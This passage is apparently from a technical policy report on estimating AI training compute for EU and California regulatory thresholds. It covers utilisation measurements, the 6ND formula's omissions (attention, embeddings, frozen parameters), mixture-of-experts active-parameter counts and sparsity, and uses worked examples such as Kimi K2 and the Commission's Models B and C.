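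Across 608 training jobs on H100s, utilisation averaged 25.0% from the counters and 25.1% from reported MFU, but the two figures for the same job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. Some of the largest gaps came from errors in the MFU formula. For jobs on 768 or more chips, the average difference was below 5 points. A gap of about that size still matters when utilisation is low, since assuming 25% instead of 20% raises the compute estimate by a quarter.

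The counters measure everything the matrix units do, including recomputation and padding. Chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros. For large matrices, this padding added 2% to 5% to the operations on average and up to about 12% in the worst cases. Padding adds as little to a model's capabilities as recomputation does, but the Commission's list of exclusions doesn't mention it, so it is unclear whether a provider may subtract it.

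Counter readings don't remove the choice of peak either. They show the share of cycles in which the matrix units were active, but not how many operations the units performed per cycle. An H100 performs twice as many per cycle in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so at 25% utilisation it runs at about 247 TFLOP/s in 16-bit and 495 TFLOP/s in 8-bit. A regulator would also need a record of which formats the training run used.

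Clock speed can cause a similar error. The H100's matrix units run at up to 1,830 MHz in these formats, but other parts of the chip reach 1,980 MHz. A developer that divides by 1,980 gets a utilisation about 8% lower. The lower figure is correct only if the developer also calculates the peak at 1,980 MHz, which gives about 1,070 TFLOP/s instead of the published 989.

In the job on 288 chips, the counters showed 25.58% after these corrections, compared with a corrected MFU of 18.45%. For the same hours and peak, the counters would give a total 39% higher. Pedersen and colleagues don't say what caused the remaining difference. A provider could leave it out under the guidelines if it was recomputation. Otherwise, the two estimates would differ by more than the 30% margin, and the provider couldn't easily claim to believe both.

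### The Commission's Model B

The Commission's estimate for Model B, the image-generating model, is just above the lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but the Commission assumed 50% utilisation to get it. At full utilisation, the model's 200,000 A100-hours would give 2.16 × 10^23 FLOP, so any utilisation below about 46% would put the estimate under the threshold.

The Commission gives no reason for choosing 50%, which it also uses for a language model, Model H. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, tentatively recommends 40% for models other than large language models. Epoch AI assumed 30% when estimating the compute of another image model, ImageGPT.

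The Commission also rounded the A100's peak down from 312 to 300 TFLOP/s. Using 312 raises every estimate by 4% and moves the break-even point to 44.5%.

| Assumed utilisation | Where the assumption comes from | Estimate at 300 TFLOP/s | Estimate at 312 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Top of Erben and colleagues' range | 1.30 × 10^23 | 1.35 × 10^23 |
| 50% | European Commission | 1.08 × 10^23 | 1.12 × 10^23 |
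| 40% | Sevilla and colleagues | 8.6 × 10^22 | 9.0 × 10^22 |
| 30% | Epoch AI's ImageGPT estimate | 6.5 × 10^22 | 6.7 × 10^22 |
| 20% | Bottom of Erben and colleagues' range | 4.3 × 10^22 | 4.5 × 10^22 |

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* lists a data-sheet peak of 156 TFLOP/s for TF32. If the developer had trained in that format, the estimate would be only 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP, even at the Commission's 50% utilisation. Epoch AI warns that an unreported number format can change an estimate by up to a factor of four.

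Model B's own developer has less freedom than this table suggests. It can look up how fast its training ran, and it has to believe that its estimate is accurate to within 30%, so if it measured 50% utilisation, it couldn't assume 20%. But if it never measured utilisation, it could cite a published source for 40%, record the assumption and stay below the threshold.

### Utilisation in recent training runs

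Erben and colleagues say that language model training typically achieves an MFU between 20% and 60%. Recent measurements are mostly in the lower half of that range, and some are below it.

The highest utilisation here, about 45%, comes from a very small project. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, reports 9.06 × 10^21 FLOP from 5,682 H100-hours on four chips. The utilisation is that total divided by what the chips could have done at full speed. Much larger runs have to spend more time moving data between chips. Tao and colleagues reached 858 TFLOP/s per chip on up to 512 of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, not counting recomputation. That would be about 38% of a 2,250 TFLOP/s peak, the figure Reflection AI uses for its own training.

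| Training | Utilisation | How it was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Neurograf, 4 chips | About 45% | Calculated from the reported total |
| Tao and colleagues, 1.2 trillion parameters | About 38% | Calculated from the reported speed, without recomputation |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 49 jobs on 1,024 chips each | 35.0% | Average MFU |
| Pedersen and colleagues, all 608 jobs | 25% | Average MFU and counter readings |
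| Beam, pre-training | 21% steady, 18% with restarts | MFU |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 9 jobs on 5,888 chips each | 13.6% | Average MFU |

The jobs at NVIDIA all came from one research group, and many were probably experiments not tuned for speed, so they may understate the utilisation a company achieves in its main training run. Still, Beam's pre-training was a main training run, and applying the Commission's 50% to all its hours, including restarts, would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.8. A developer that assumes much less than 50% may be estimating accurately.

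That makes a convenient assumption hard to challenge. If the developer with 7 million H100-hours trained entirely in 16-bit, its estimate would be 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation and 9.97 × 10^24 at 40%. Across Erben and colleagues' full range, the estimate would run from 5.0 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25. Only a measurement can show which figure is right, and developers don't always have one. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of NVIDIA's own clusters, MFU was reported for only about 20% of the work running there.

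## Estimating from architecture: what the 6ND formula leaves out

An architecture-based estimate needs no utilisation figure, but the usual shortcut, 6ND, counts only operations that involve a parameter. It omits most of the computation in attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, and its result depends on which parameters the developer includes in N. These gaps are a few percent for most large models but can exceed the EU's 30% margin for small models or for training on very long texts.

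### Where the 6 comes from

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the formula for the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer spends most of its operations on matrix multiplication. For each token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input number and adds the product to a running sum. The forward pass therefore takes two operations per parameter per token.

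The backward pass takes four operations per parameter for each token. The chip calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the previous layer, and how the error depends on the parameter, so that it can adjust the parameter. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, as in the forward pass. With N parameters and D tokens, the two passes together take (2 + 4) × N × D, or 6ND, operations.

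### Counting a multiply-add as one operation

Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition in a single step, called a multiply-add, and some researchers count it as one operation. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), a paper on language models that process long texts, gives cost formulas in FLOP that come to one operation per parameter per token in the forward pass. Under this convention, 6ND becomes 3ND, and the count for a run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP falls to 7.0 × 10^24.

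The European Commission's formula uses a factor of 6, which counts a multiply-add as two operations, though its guidelines don't state this convention. Its hardware examples also use manufacturers' peak speeds, which count the same way. Epoch AI counts two because manufacturers do. A provider in the EU therefore can't use 3ND, which counts a multiply-add as one operation. A 3ND estimate would also be half the 6ND figure, well outside the 30% margin.

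California's SB 53 gives no formula and doesn't expressly rule out counting a multiply-add as one operation. A developer could argue for that count because the chip performs a multiply-add in one step. The argument is weak, since a multiplication and an addition are two operations in ordinary arithmetic and in the chip's data sheet.

### The attention term

In each layer of a transformer, attention compares a token with the tokens before it and combines information from them. N includes the parameters used to prepare the tokens for this comparison, but the comparison itself uses no parameters, so 6ND leaves it out.

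The compute used by attention depends on the context length n, the number of tokens the model processes together, and the width d, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Comparing one token with another takes about 2d operations, and adding the other token's information takes another 2d. In most language models attention is causal, so each token is compared only with itself and earlier tokens. On average that is half the context, so one layer needs 4d × n/2 = 2nd operations per token in the forward pass. The backward pass takes twice as many, for a total of 6nd per token per layer.

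A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, which account for 6 × 12d² = 72d² operations per token. The ratio of attention to 6ND is therefore:

6nd / 72d² = n / (12d)

At a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the ratio is 131,072 / 49,152, or about 2.7. The full count is then about 3.7 times 6ND.

| Context length | Full count ÷ 6ND, width 4,096 | Full count ÷ 6ND, width 16,384 |
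|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 8,192 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| 32,768 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| 131,072 | 3.67 | 1.67 |

The exact ratio of context length to width depends on the model's design, but attention always becomes significant at shorter context lengths in narrower models. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) says that attention in its own models uses as much compute as everything else when the context length is 16 times the width, compared with 12 times for the standard layer.

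*MegaTrain* (2026), a paper on training large models with a single chip, reports a timing test in which training took about 0.17 milliseconds per token at a context of about 1,000 tokens and 1.66 milliseconds at about 512,000. The 6ND formula gives the same compute per token at both lengths, even though the chip took about ten times as long per token at the longer context and performed more operations per second.

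*MegaTrain* also uses an attention term twice as large as the one above. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues found the same doubling in two earlier papers. They think it probably comes from overlooking that attention is causal. At a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072, the doubled term would raise the full count from 3.7 to 6.3 times 6ND.

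The smaller number is right if the software skips comparisons with later tokens. Some software calculates them and then discards the results, so the chips do perform the extra operations. The Commission's list of exclusions doesn't mention these operations and, as with padding, it's unclear whether a provider may leave them out.

### Shorter attention

Many developers reduce the compute needed for long contexts by limiting which tokens the model compares. Sliding-window attention compares each token only with a fixed number of the most recent ones. If the window is w tokens and much shorter than the context, the ratio of the omitted attention compute to 6ND is about w / (6d), regardless of context length. The divisor is 6 instead of 12 because nearly every token is compared with a full window, whereas in ordinary causal attention the average token is compared with only half the context.

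At a width of 4,096, an attention window of 4,096 tokens reduces the full count from 3.7 times 6ND to about 1.17 times. Some models use a window in most layers and full attention in the rest. If five layers in six use the window, the full count is about 1.6 times 6ND.

Sparse attention selects some tokens from anywhere in the context instead of the most recent ones. In *Nested Sparsity*, the compute used for attention falls in proportion to the share of the context that the model uses. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (2025) uses documents of 65,536 tokens to compare ordinary attention with a variant that needs less compute. With the same compute, the model with the variant could train for many more steps.

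The 6ND formula gives the same result for two models with the same number of parameters and training tokens, whichever kind of attention they use. It therefore understates compute most for models with full attention and long contexts.

### When the omission matters

Developers usually train on short contexts for most of the run and extend them near the end. Erben and colleagues use Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as an example. About 95% of its training used contexts of around 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used 131,000. The 6ND formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more.

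The ratio above gives nearly the same gap. The token-weighted average context was about 14,000 tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention should add about 14,000 / (12 × 16,384), or 7%.

Erben and colleagues conclude that 6ND is good enough in most cases. They recommend a more detailed formula if developers start training mainly on sequences longer than 100,000 tokens, or if the hardware-based estimate differs significantly from 6ND. That length limit seems too high for the EU's rules. If attention is the only omission, 6ND stays within the Commission's 30% margin as long as n / (12d) is at most 0.3, so the average context n can be up to 3.6 times the model's width d. That is about 59,000 tokens for a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, but about 15,000 at a width of 4,096.

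Even within the margin, 6ND's omission of attention compute can move a model below a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP. A transformer with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 has about 64 billion parameters. If the developer trains it on 23 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP. With full attention and an average context of 16,384 tokens, the detailed count is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The ratio between the two estimates, the discretionary band, is 1.17.

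The guidelines let a provider use 6ND for such a model if it reasonably believes the omission is small. A provider that has already calculated the higher figure has a weaker case for using 6ND, because it knows the model is above the threshold.

The developer also has some choice over the context length in a detailed calculation. Developers often pack many short documents together to fill a sequence of 131,072 tokens. If the software compares tokens only within the same document, the compute used for attention depends on the length of the documents rather than the length of the sequence. Using the shorter lengths is then correct, but a regulator would need to know how the software treated document boundaries. Erben and colleagues note that an accurate estimate needs the average length of the training texts.

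### Footnote 13

The Commission offers its formula for "some dense large language models", where dense means that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Footnote 13 of the guidelines defines a large model as one with many more parameters than a twelfth of its context length. According to the footnote, this ensures that context-dependent compute is negligible.

The test in the Commission's footnote uses the wrong quantity. It compares one twelfth of the context length with the number of parameters, whereas Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper the Commission cites for the formula, compare it with the model's width. Their condition follows from the ratio n / (12d), where n is the context length and d is the width. This ratio is small when d is much larger than n/12.

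One twelfth of a 131,072-token context is about 10,900. Kaplan and colleagues' condition requires a model's width to be well above that number, and few models are that wide. The footnote's condition requires only that the parameter count be significantly above 10,900, and a single layer of width 4,096 has about 200 million parameters. A model with a billion parameters would fail the footnote's condition only if its context approached 12 billion tokens.

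*Pixel-Resolved Long-Context Learning for Turbulence at Exascale* (2025), a paper on simulating turbulent flow, gives an example of how far off the result can be. For the same amount of data, training a model of 5 million parameters on sequences of a million tokens takes about as much compute as training a model of a billion parameters on sequences of 57,000. The smaller model easily passes the footnote's test, since a twelfth of a million is about 83,000, but under 6ND its estimated compute is one two-hundredth of the larger model's.

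The footnote is probably a drafting mistake. It also cites footnote 16 for support, although the reference to Kaplan and colleagues is in footnote 14. A provider could still use the footnote's literal wording to justify applying 6ND to a model trained mainly on long contexts, but that would not help much, because the 30% margin applies to every method. A provider that knows its model's width and context length can quickly calculate the attention term, and if attention triples the total, the provider cannot believe that 6ND is accurate to within 30%.

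Replacing "parameters" with "width" would not fully correct the footnote. In a standard transformer with full causal attention, attention doubles the compute when the width is one twelfth of the average context length. The omission stays below 10% only if the width is at least five sixths of that length.

### Embeddings and the output layer

A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, in a table called the input embedding. The output layer turns the model's final list of numbers into a score for every token. Each needs a matrix with vocabulary size × width parameters.

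For each token, the chip only looks up one row of the input embedding table, which Epoch AI counts as zero FLOP. In the output layer, by contrast, the chip multiplies the whole matrix by the token's list of numbers, so each parameter takes the usual six operations per token in training. N should therefore include the output layer but not the input embedding.

Kaplan and colleagues left both out of N because doing so made their predictions of model performance more consistent. This was sensible for studying performance, but it underestimates compute. Porian and colleagues measured the effect on models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a context of 2,048 tokens.

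| Parameters, including the output layer | Change if N leaves out the output layer | Change if the count includes attention |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 million | −93.5% | +11.4% |
| 108.5 million | −29.7% | +18.1% |
| 901.7 million | −8.4% | +10.2% |

For small models, the compute that 6ND leaves out can be larger than the 6ND estimate itself. *Don't be lazy* (2025), a study of how to train deep models efficiently, lists a narrow 63-layer model with about 50 million non-embedding parameters. The detailed compute count for this model is 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP, about 2.8 times the 6ND estimate for those parameters and 1.8 times the estimate for all 75.5 million. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also warns that leaving out embeddings or attention causes systematic errors for small models with long contexts.

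Some researchers also count the input embedding. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) includes embedding matrices in both its parameter and operation counts, and notes that they contribute little to either for large models.

### The Commission's Model C

Whether a small model exceeds the lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP can depend on its embeddings. One of the Commission's examples, Model C, is a language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. The Commission's formula puts its training compute at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

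The Commission doesn't name the model, but the figures match Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team. On its model card, Qwen gives 0.6 billion parameters, of which 0.44 billion are not embeddings, and 36 trillion tokens. With the smaller parameter count, the estimate falls below the threshold:

6 × (0.44 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Qwen publishes both parameter counts next to each other, and both are correct, but the lower estimate leaves out operations that the chips performed. The model has a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 152,000, according to the *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B (Aria Quant Bundle, q4)*, which a third party wrote for a compressed version. The card also says that the model uses the same matrix for the input embedding and the output layer. That matrix has about 156 million parameters, which fits the difference between Qwen's two counts.

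The matrix takes almost no compute as an input embedding, but as an output layer it takes 6 × (156 × 10^6) × (36 × 10^12), or about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Adding this to 9.5 × 10^22 gives 1.29 × 10^23, almost exactly the Commission's figure. The model's total parameter count happens to be the right N because the model uses one matrix for both purposes.

The guidelines are inconsistent about which parameter count to use. The Commission defines P in its formula as the total number of parameters, but footnote 13 describes 6PD as the "non-embedding compute". A provider could cite the footnote to justify the lower count. But for Model C, the full total is about 36% above the lower estimate, even without attention. This puts the lower estimate just outside the 30% margin, so a provider that knows about the gap can't use that estimate.

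For other models, the lower count would be within the margin. Porian and colleagues' 612-million-parameter model is about the same size as Model C, but leaving out its output layer lowers the estimate by only 10.8%, because its vocabulary is a third the size of Model C's. If a developer trained such a model with 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, the non-embedding count would give 9.4 × 10^22.

If a model has separate input and output embedding matrices, the total parameter count is too high instead. A version of Model C with a separate input embedding would have about 756 million parameters, for which 6PD gives 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer could correctly leave out the input embedding and report 1.3 × 10^23. Both estimates are within the margin, so the discretionary band from this choice is about 1.26.

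Counting attention changes the estimate for Model C more than either choice does. The third-party card lists 28 layers and 16 attention heads (parts of a layer that compare tokens separately), each 128 wide. The combined width of the heads is 2,048, twice the width of the model, so the ratio n / (12d) is too low. The attention term is 6 × 28 × 2,048 × n operations per token. At an average context of 4,096 tokens, this adds about 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

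| What the estimate includes | Estimate for Model C |
|---|---|
| Parameters other than embeddings | 9.5 × 10^22 |
| All parameters (the Commission's figure) | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| All parameters, and attention at an average context of 4,096 | 1.8 × 10^23 |

The Commission's estimate for Model C is therefore within its 30% margin only if the average context was below about 3,100 tokens. This doesn't affect the model's legal status, because its compute is above 10^23 either way. But a developer that followed the example for a slightly smaller training run could get 9 × 10^22 when the full count was 1.25 × 10^23.

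Near the 10^25 threshold, embeddings matter much less. In the 64-billion-parameter example, a vocabulary of 152,000 would make the output layer about 2% of the total. The Frontier Model Forum allows omissions of less than 5%, which would cover this output layer but not that of a model like Model C.

### Frozen parameters

Developers often train only some of a model's parameters and freeze the rest, leaving them unchanged. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter instead of six. The forward pass still takes two, and passing the error back through the frozen layer takes two more. The chip skips only the two operations that would calculate how to adjust the parameter.

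The number falls to two if no trainable parameters come before the frozen ones, because training then does not need to pass the error back through them. This happens when a developer attaches a finished image-processing component to the input of a language model and trains only the language model.

Suppose a company adapts a model with 70 billion frozen parameters by adding 700 million trainable ones throughout its layers, and trains these on 100 billion tokens. The frozen parameters take 4 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the new ones add 4 × 10^20. Applying 6ND to all the parameters would overestimate the total at 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

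A much worse error is to use only the trainable parameters as N. This gives 4.2 × 10^20, which is almost 70 times too low and far outside the 30% margin. The Commission's narrow definition of training compute covers compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". That includes the operations on frozen parameters, because the chip can't calculate any update without running the tokens through them, but a company might read the definition as covering only the parameters that change.

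### Prediction heads, vision encoders and optimiser steps

The formula's other omissions are usually small for a large language model. The table gives their size for the same 64-billion-parameter model, with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and a parameter update every 4 million tokens.

| Operations that 6ND may leave out | Addition to the estimate |
|---|---|
| One extra prediction head | 1.9% |
| One extra prediction head with its own transformer layer | 3.2% |
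| Vision encoder with 1 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion image patches | 0.1% |
| Optimiser steps with Adam | Less than 0.0001% |
| Optimiser steps with Muon | About 1% |

Some developers add prediction heads so that the model learns to predict several tokens ahead. Each head needs its own pass through an output matrix, even if it shares that matrix with the main output layer. A developer may remove the heads before release, in which case the published parameter count doesn't include them. Their compute still belongs in the estimate, because their prediction errors also update the main model's parameters. In a small model with a large vocabulary, the heads can account for a large share of the compute. One extra head would add about 26% to the Commission's estimate for Model C.

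A vision encoder turns an image into lists of numbers for the language model. It divides the image into patches and processes them with its own parameters. Since text doesn't go through the encoder, a developer needs to calculate 6ND separately for each component and add the results. Convolutional image models, an older type, reuse each parameter at many positions in the image, so their compute depends on the image size as well as the parameter count.

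Estimates that use a single N and D can be badly wrong for models with two components of similar size. Suppose an image encoder has 300 million parameters and processes 256 patches per image, and a text encoder has 100 million and processes the 77 tokens of each caption. Applying 6ND to each encoder separately gives a total of about 5.1 × 10^11 FLOP for one image and its caption. Applying it once to all 400 million parameters and all 333 patches and tokens gives 8.0 × 10^11, about 58% too much.

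*ScAn-Bench* (2026) tested methods for predicting the best model size for a given amount of compute. One method that relied on 6ND worked for ordinary language models but failed for models trained on images and captions, because 6ND didn't describe their compute.

The optimiser is the procedure that changes the parameters at the end of each training step. Adam, a common choice, performs perhaps 15 operations per parameter per step, whereas the forward and backward passes take six operations per parameter for every token in the step. Kaplan and colleagues used about 524,000 tokens per step, so Adam added only about 0.0005% to their compute. Its share shrinks as the number of tokens per step grows. Muon, a newer optimiser, uses more compute because it multiplies matrices in every step, but it would add only about 1% in this example.

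## Counting mixture-of-experts, sparse and low-precision models

The 6ND formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large language models use only a small fraction of them, so N could mean either the total number of parameters or the number used for each token (the active parameters). For Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using the total gives an estimate 32 times as high as using the active parameters. The lower estimate is much closer to the number of operations the chips performed, so a low figure does not by itself show that the developer chose a method because it gives a low result. Developers can still choose which parameters to count as active, but this affects the estimate less.

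### How routing works

A transformer layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer replaces the feed-forward block in most layers with many smaller ones, called experts. Each token then goes through four steps:

1. The chip multiplies the token's list of numbers by a small matrix, the router, to get a score for every expert.
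2. The software selects the experts with the highest scores, for example 8 out of 384.
3. The chip runs the token through the selected experts only.
4. The software adds up their outputs, weighted by score, along with the output of any shared expert, which processes every token.

In the backward pass, the error passes back only through the experts that processed the token. The chips therefore perform about six operations per token for each parameter in a selected expert, and none for those in the other experts.

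If an expert processes one token in 48, its parameters require only a 48th of the operations they would in a dense model. Using the total parameter count in the formula therefore overstates compute. This is true even though different tokens go to different experts and training eventually adjusts nearly all the parameters.

### Kimi K2

The model's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 1.04 trillion parameters in total, 32.6 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion pre-training tokens. The two estimates are:

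active: 6 × (32.6 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP
total: 6 × (1.04 × 10^12) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's dimensions explain the gap. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, and 60 of the 61 layers have 384 routed experts and one shared expert. Together, these experts have about 1.02 trillion parameters, or 98% of the model's total. A token uses nine experts in each of the 60 layers, which adds up to 23.8 billion parameters. The other 8.8 billion active parameters are mostly in attention and the output layer.

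The European Commission's 6PD formula uses total parameters and covers only "some dense" models. The Commission's annex doesn't mention active parameters or mixture-of-experts models, which fall under its general rule of multiplying the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Erben and colleagues recommend a shortcut for that calculation, which is to use active parameters in 6PD instead of total parameters.

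A provider that used Kimi K2's total parameter count in the 6PD formula would report 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP. With the 30% margin, it would be claiming that the true value is at least 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 20 times the active-parameter estimate. The guidelines therefore rule out the higher figure, even though it looks more cautious.

If the developer measured utilisation, a hardware-based estimate needs no correction for unused experts, because the chips do no work for them. Erben and colleagues' advice to "adjust utilisation rates" for these models could lead a developer to multiply a measured utilisation by the share of active parameters. That would make the same deduction twice and lower Kimi K2's estimate to 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

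Parameters that a model doesn't use for a given token still make it more capable. In small-scale experiments, the Kimi team kept the number of active parameters fixed and found that adding experts lowered the prediction error. A model with 8 times as many experts as it used per token needed 1.69 times as many operations to reach a given error as one with 48 times as many. If this held at full scale, the less sparse design would need about 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP to match Kimi K2, which is half the EU's higher threshold. The benefit may be a reason to lower the threshold, but it doesn't change how many operations the chips performed.

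The gap is similar in other recent models. Kimi K2 has 54% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model of similar design, but fewer active ones. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, trained from scratch on 8.5 trillion tokens. The model's estimated training compute is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP counting only active parameters and 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP counting all of them.

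Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, may be much closer to the threshold. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. If we assume Moonshot AI again trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, the active-parameter estimate would be 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. An estimate 3.5% higher would exceed 10^25, so whether the model crosses the threshold could depend on which parameters are counted as active.

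### Shared experts and routers

Developers can't accurately calculate a model's active parameters by multiplying its total parameters by the fraction of experts used. Kimi K2 uses one in 48 of its routed experts for each token, and a 48th of its total is 21.7 billion parameters. The real active count is 50% higher because every token also goes through attention, the shared experts and the output layer. The shortcut therefore gives a count that is a third too low, which is outside the 30% margin.

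Kimi K2's shared experts make up about 8% of its active parameters. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages in which the share is about 14%, because the shared experts are twice as wide as the routed ones. Nothing in the guidelines lets a provider leave out shared experts, though an estimate that omitted only them would still be within the margin.

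Attention parameters matter more, making up 19% of the active parameters in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In the Indian-language model, the experts make up only 55% of the active parameters, so counting only the experts would lower the estimate by almost half.

Kimi K2's routers have about 165 million parameters, or 0.5% of its active parameters. Leaving them out, as the Frontier Model Forum allows, makes almost no difference for this model.

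### Embeddings in the active count

As in dense models, an accurate count includes the output layer but not the input embedding. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that papers differ on whether to include these layers in active counts, and its own count includes both. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes another family of open models, gives active counts that include neither.

| Model | Published active parameters | What the count includes | With the output layer only |
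|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.13 billion | Output layer | 5.13 billion |
| Indian-language model, higher count | 3.75 billion | Both | 3.31 billion |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 23.6 billion | Neither | 25.1 billion |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 4.67 billion | Neither | 5.31 billion |

Whether a developer counts the output layer matters more in mixture-of-experts models than their total size suggests, because that layer is large compared with the few parameters that process each token. For a model like K2-Horizon 36B-A4B trained on 3.4 trillion tokens, the published active parameter count would give 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Adding the output layer would raise the estimate to 1.08 × 10^23, above the EU's lower threshold. The two figures are within 30% of each other, so an outsider would have trouble showing that reporting the lower one broke the guidelines.

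Input embeddings can also make the total parameter count misleading. LongCat-Flash-Lite, described in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), has 68.5 billion parameters, but 46% of them are in embeddings for short sequences of tokens, and the model uses at most 4.5 billion per token.

Some active parameter counts describe the finished model in use rather than in training. *KITE* (2026) presents a model with two stacks of layers, which has 2.16 billion active parameters when it generates a token but 1.12 billion when it only reads one. A training estimate has to count the layers that tokens went through in training. If tokens went through both stacks, using the 1.12 billion figure would roughly halve the estimate.

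### Operations that depend on the whole model or the context

An estimate based on the active parameter count, like one based on the total, leaves out the compute used to compare tokens in attention. Kimi K2's pre-training mostly used a context of 4,096 tokens. If its attention heads together are as wide as the model, including these comparisons raises the estimate by about 5%, and wider heads would raise it more.

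The rule about active parameters doesn't apply to the optimiser, which updates the inactive ones too. Kimi K2 used a version of Muon, which would take about 5 × 10^16 operations per step for the full trillion parameters, assuming the usual five rounds of matrix multiplication. Each step processed 67 million tokens, so the optimiser adds only about 0.4% to the step's compute.

### Dropped tokens and padding

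Routers don't spread tokens evenly across experts. The Kimi team mentions that uneven loads early in training could have crashed the run by filling the chips' memory. Some developers therefore give each expert a fixed capacity.

Suppose a batch has 48,000 tokens and each goes to 8 of 384 experts, so each expert receives 1,000 on average. The developer sets each expert's capacity at 1,250 tokens. If an expert receives 1,400 tokens, the software drops 150 of them, which skip that expert and continue to the next layer. If another receives 800, the software fills the remaining 450 places with zeros, and the chip multiplies those zeros as if they were tokens.

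With this method, the chips perform 25% more operations in the routed experts than the active parameter count implies. Routed experts hold about 65% of Kimi K2's active parameters, so a model of the same design with this capacity would need about 16% more operations overall. But if the software dropped 5% of the token assignments to experts, the operations on real tokens would be about 3% below the usual estimate.

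As with the padding of matrix blocks, it is unclear whether a provider may leave this padding out. A developer could get the lowest figure by subtracting the dropped tokens and leaving out the padding. A hardware-based estimate would include the padding automatically. Other developers don't use fixed capacities, so neither correction applies to them.

### When the number of active parameters varies

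In some models, the number of experts that do any computation varies by token. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes "zero-computation" experts, which return a token unchanged. When the router selects one of these, the token takes less computation.

The LongCat team tested the idea on a model that used 4.2 to 7.0 billion parameters per token. The team kept the average at eight ordinary experts per token to match the compute of a model that always used 6 billion parameters. The right parameter count (N) for an estimate is therefore about 6 billion. Using 4.2 billion would give a figure 30% lower, so the true value would be 43% above the reported one, outside the Commission's margin.

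The midpoint of the range, 5.6 billion, is harder to object to because it is only 7% below the average of 6 billion. If a developer trained such a model on 2.9 trillion tokens, the midpoint would give 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP and the average would give 1.04 × 10^23. The guidelines don't specify how to average, but a developer that logs its routers' selections can calculate the average directly and has little reason to use the midpoint.

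### Skipping zeros or multiplying them

A model's matrices can also be sparse, usually in a fixed pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four parameters are zero. The sparse peak speeds on chip data sheets assume this pattern. The chip may skip the zeros or multiply them, and the result is the same.

Erben and colleagues would count only operations on non-zero parameters. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should also count multiplications by zero if the chips carry them out, because leaving out operations that seem theoretically unnecessary makes the total easier to manipulate. They apply the same argument to dropout, a training method that randomly sets some intermediate results to zero.

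For a fully 2:4 sparse model with a 6ND estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues' rule gives 6.0 × 10^24. If the chips multiplied all the zeros, Casper and colleagues' rule gives 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission describes the architecture-based method as estimating the operations "performed", and this wording favours the higher figure when the chips multiply the zeros.

If the chips did skip zeros, the saving depends on which calculations they skipped them in. Skipping half the operations in the forward pass reduces the count from 6ND to 5ND. Also skipping half of those that pass the error back through each layer reduces it to 4ND. The count falls to 3ND only if the chips also skip half the operations that calculate the parameter adjustments. A developer that used 3ND when its chips skipped zeros only in the forward pass would underreport its compute by 40%.

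Hardware-based estimates have the opposite problem. Erben and colleagues say that developers should use the peak speed for this kind of sparsity, but manufacturers calculate that peak as if the chip had performed the operations it skips. If utilisation is measured against that peak, the hardware-based estimate includes the skipped operations, which Erben and colleagues leave out of the architecture-based estimate, and the two methods would differ by a factor of two for the same run.

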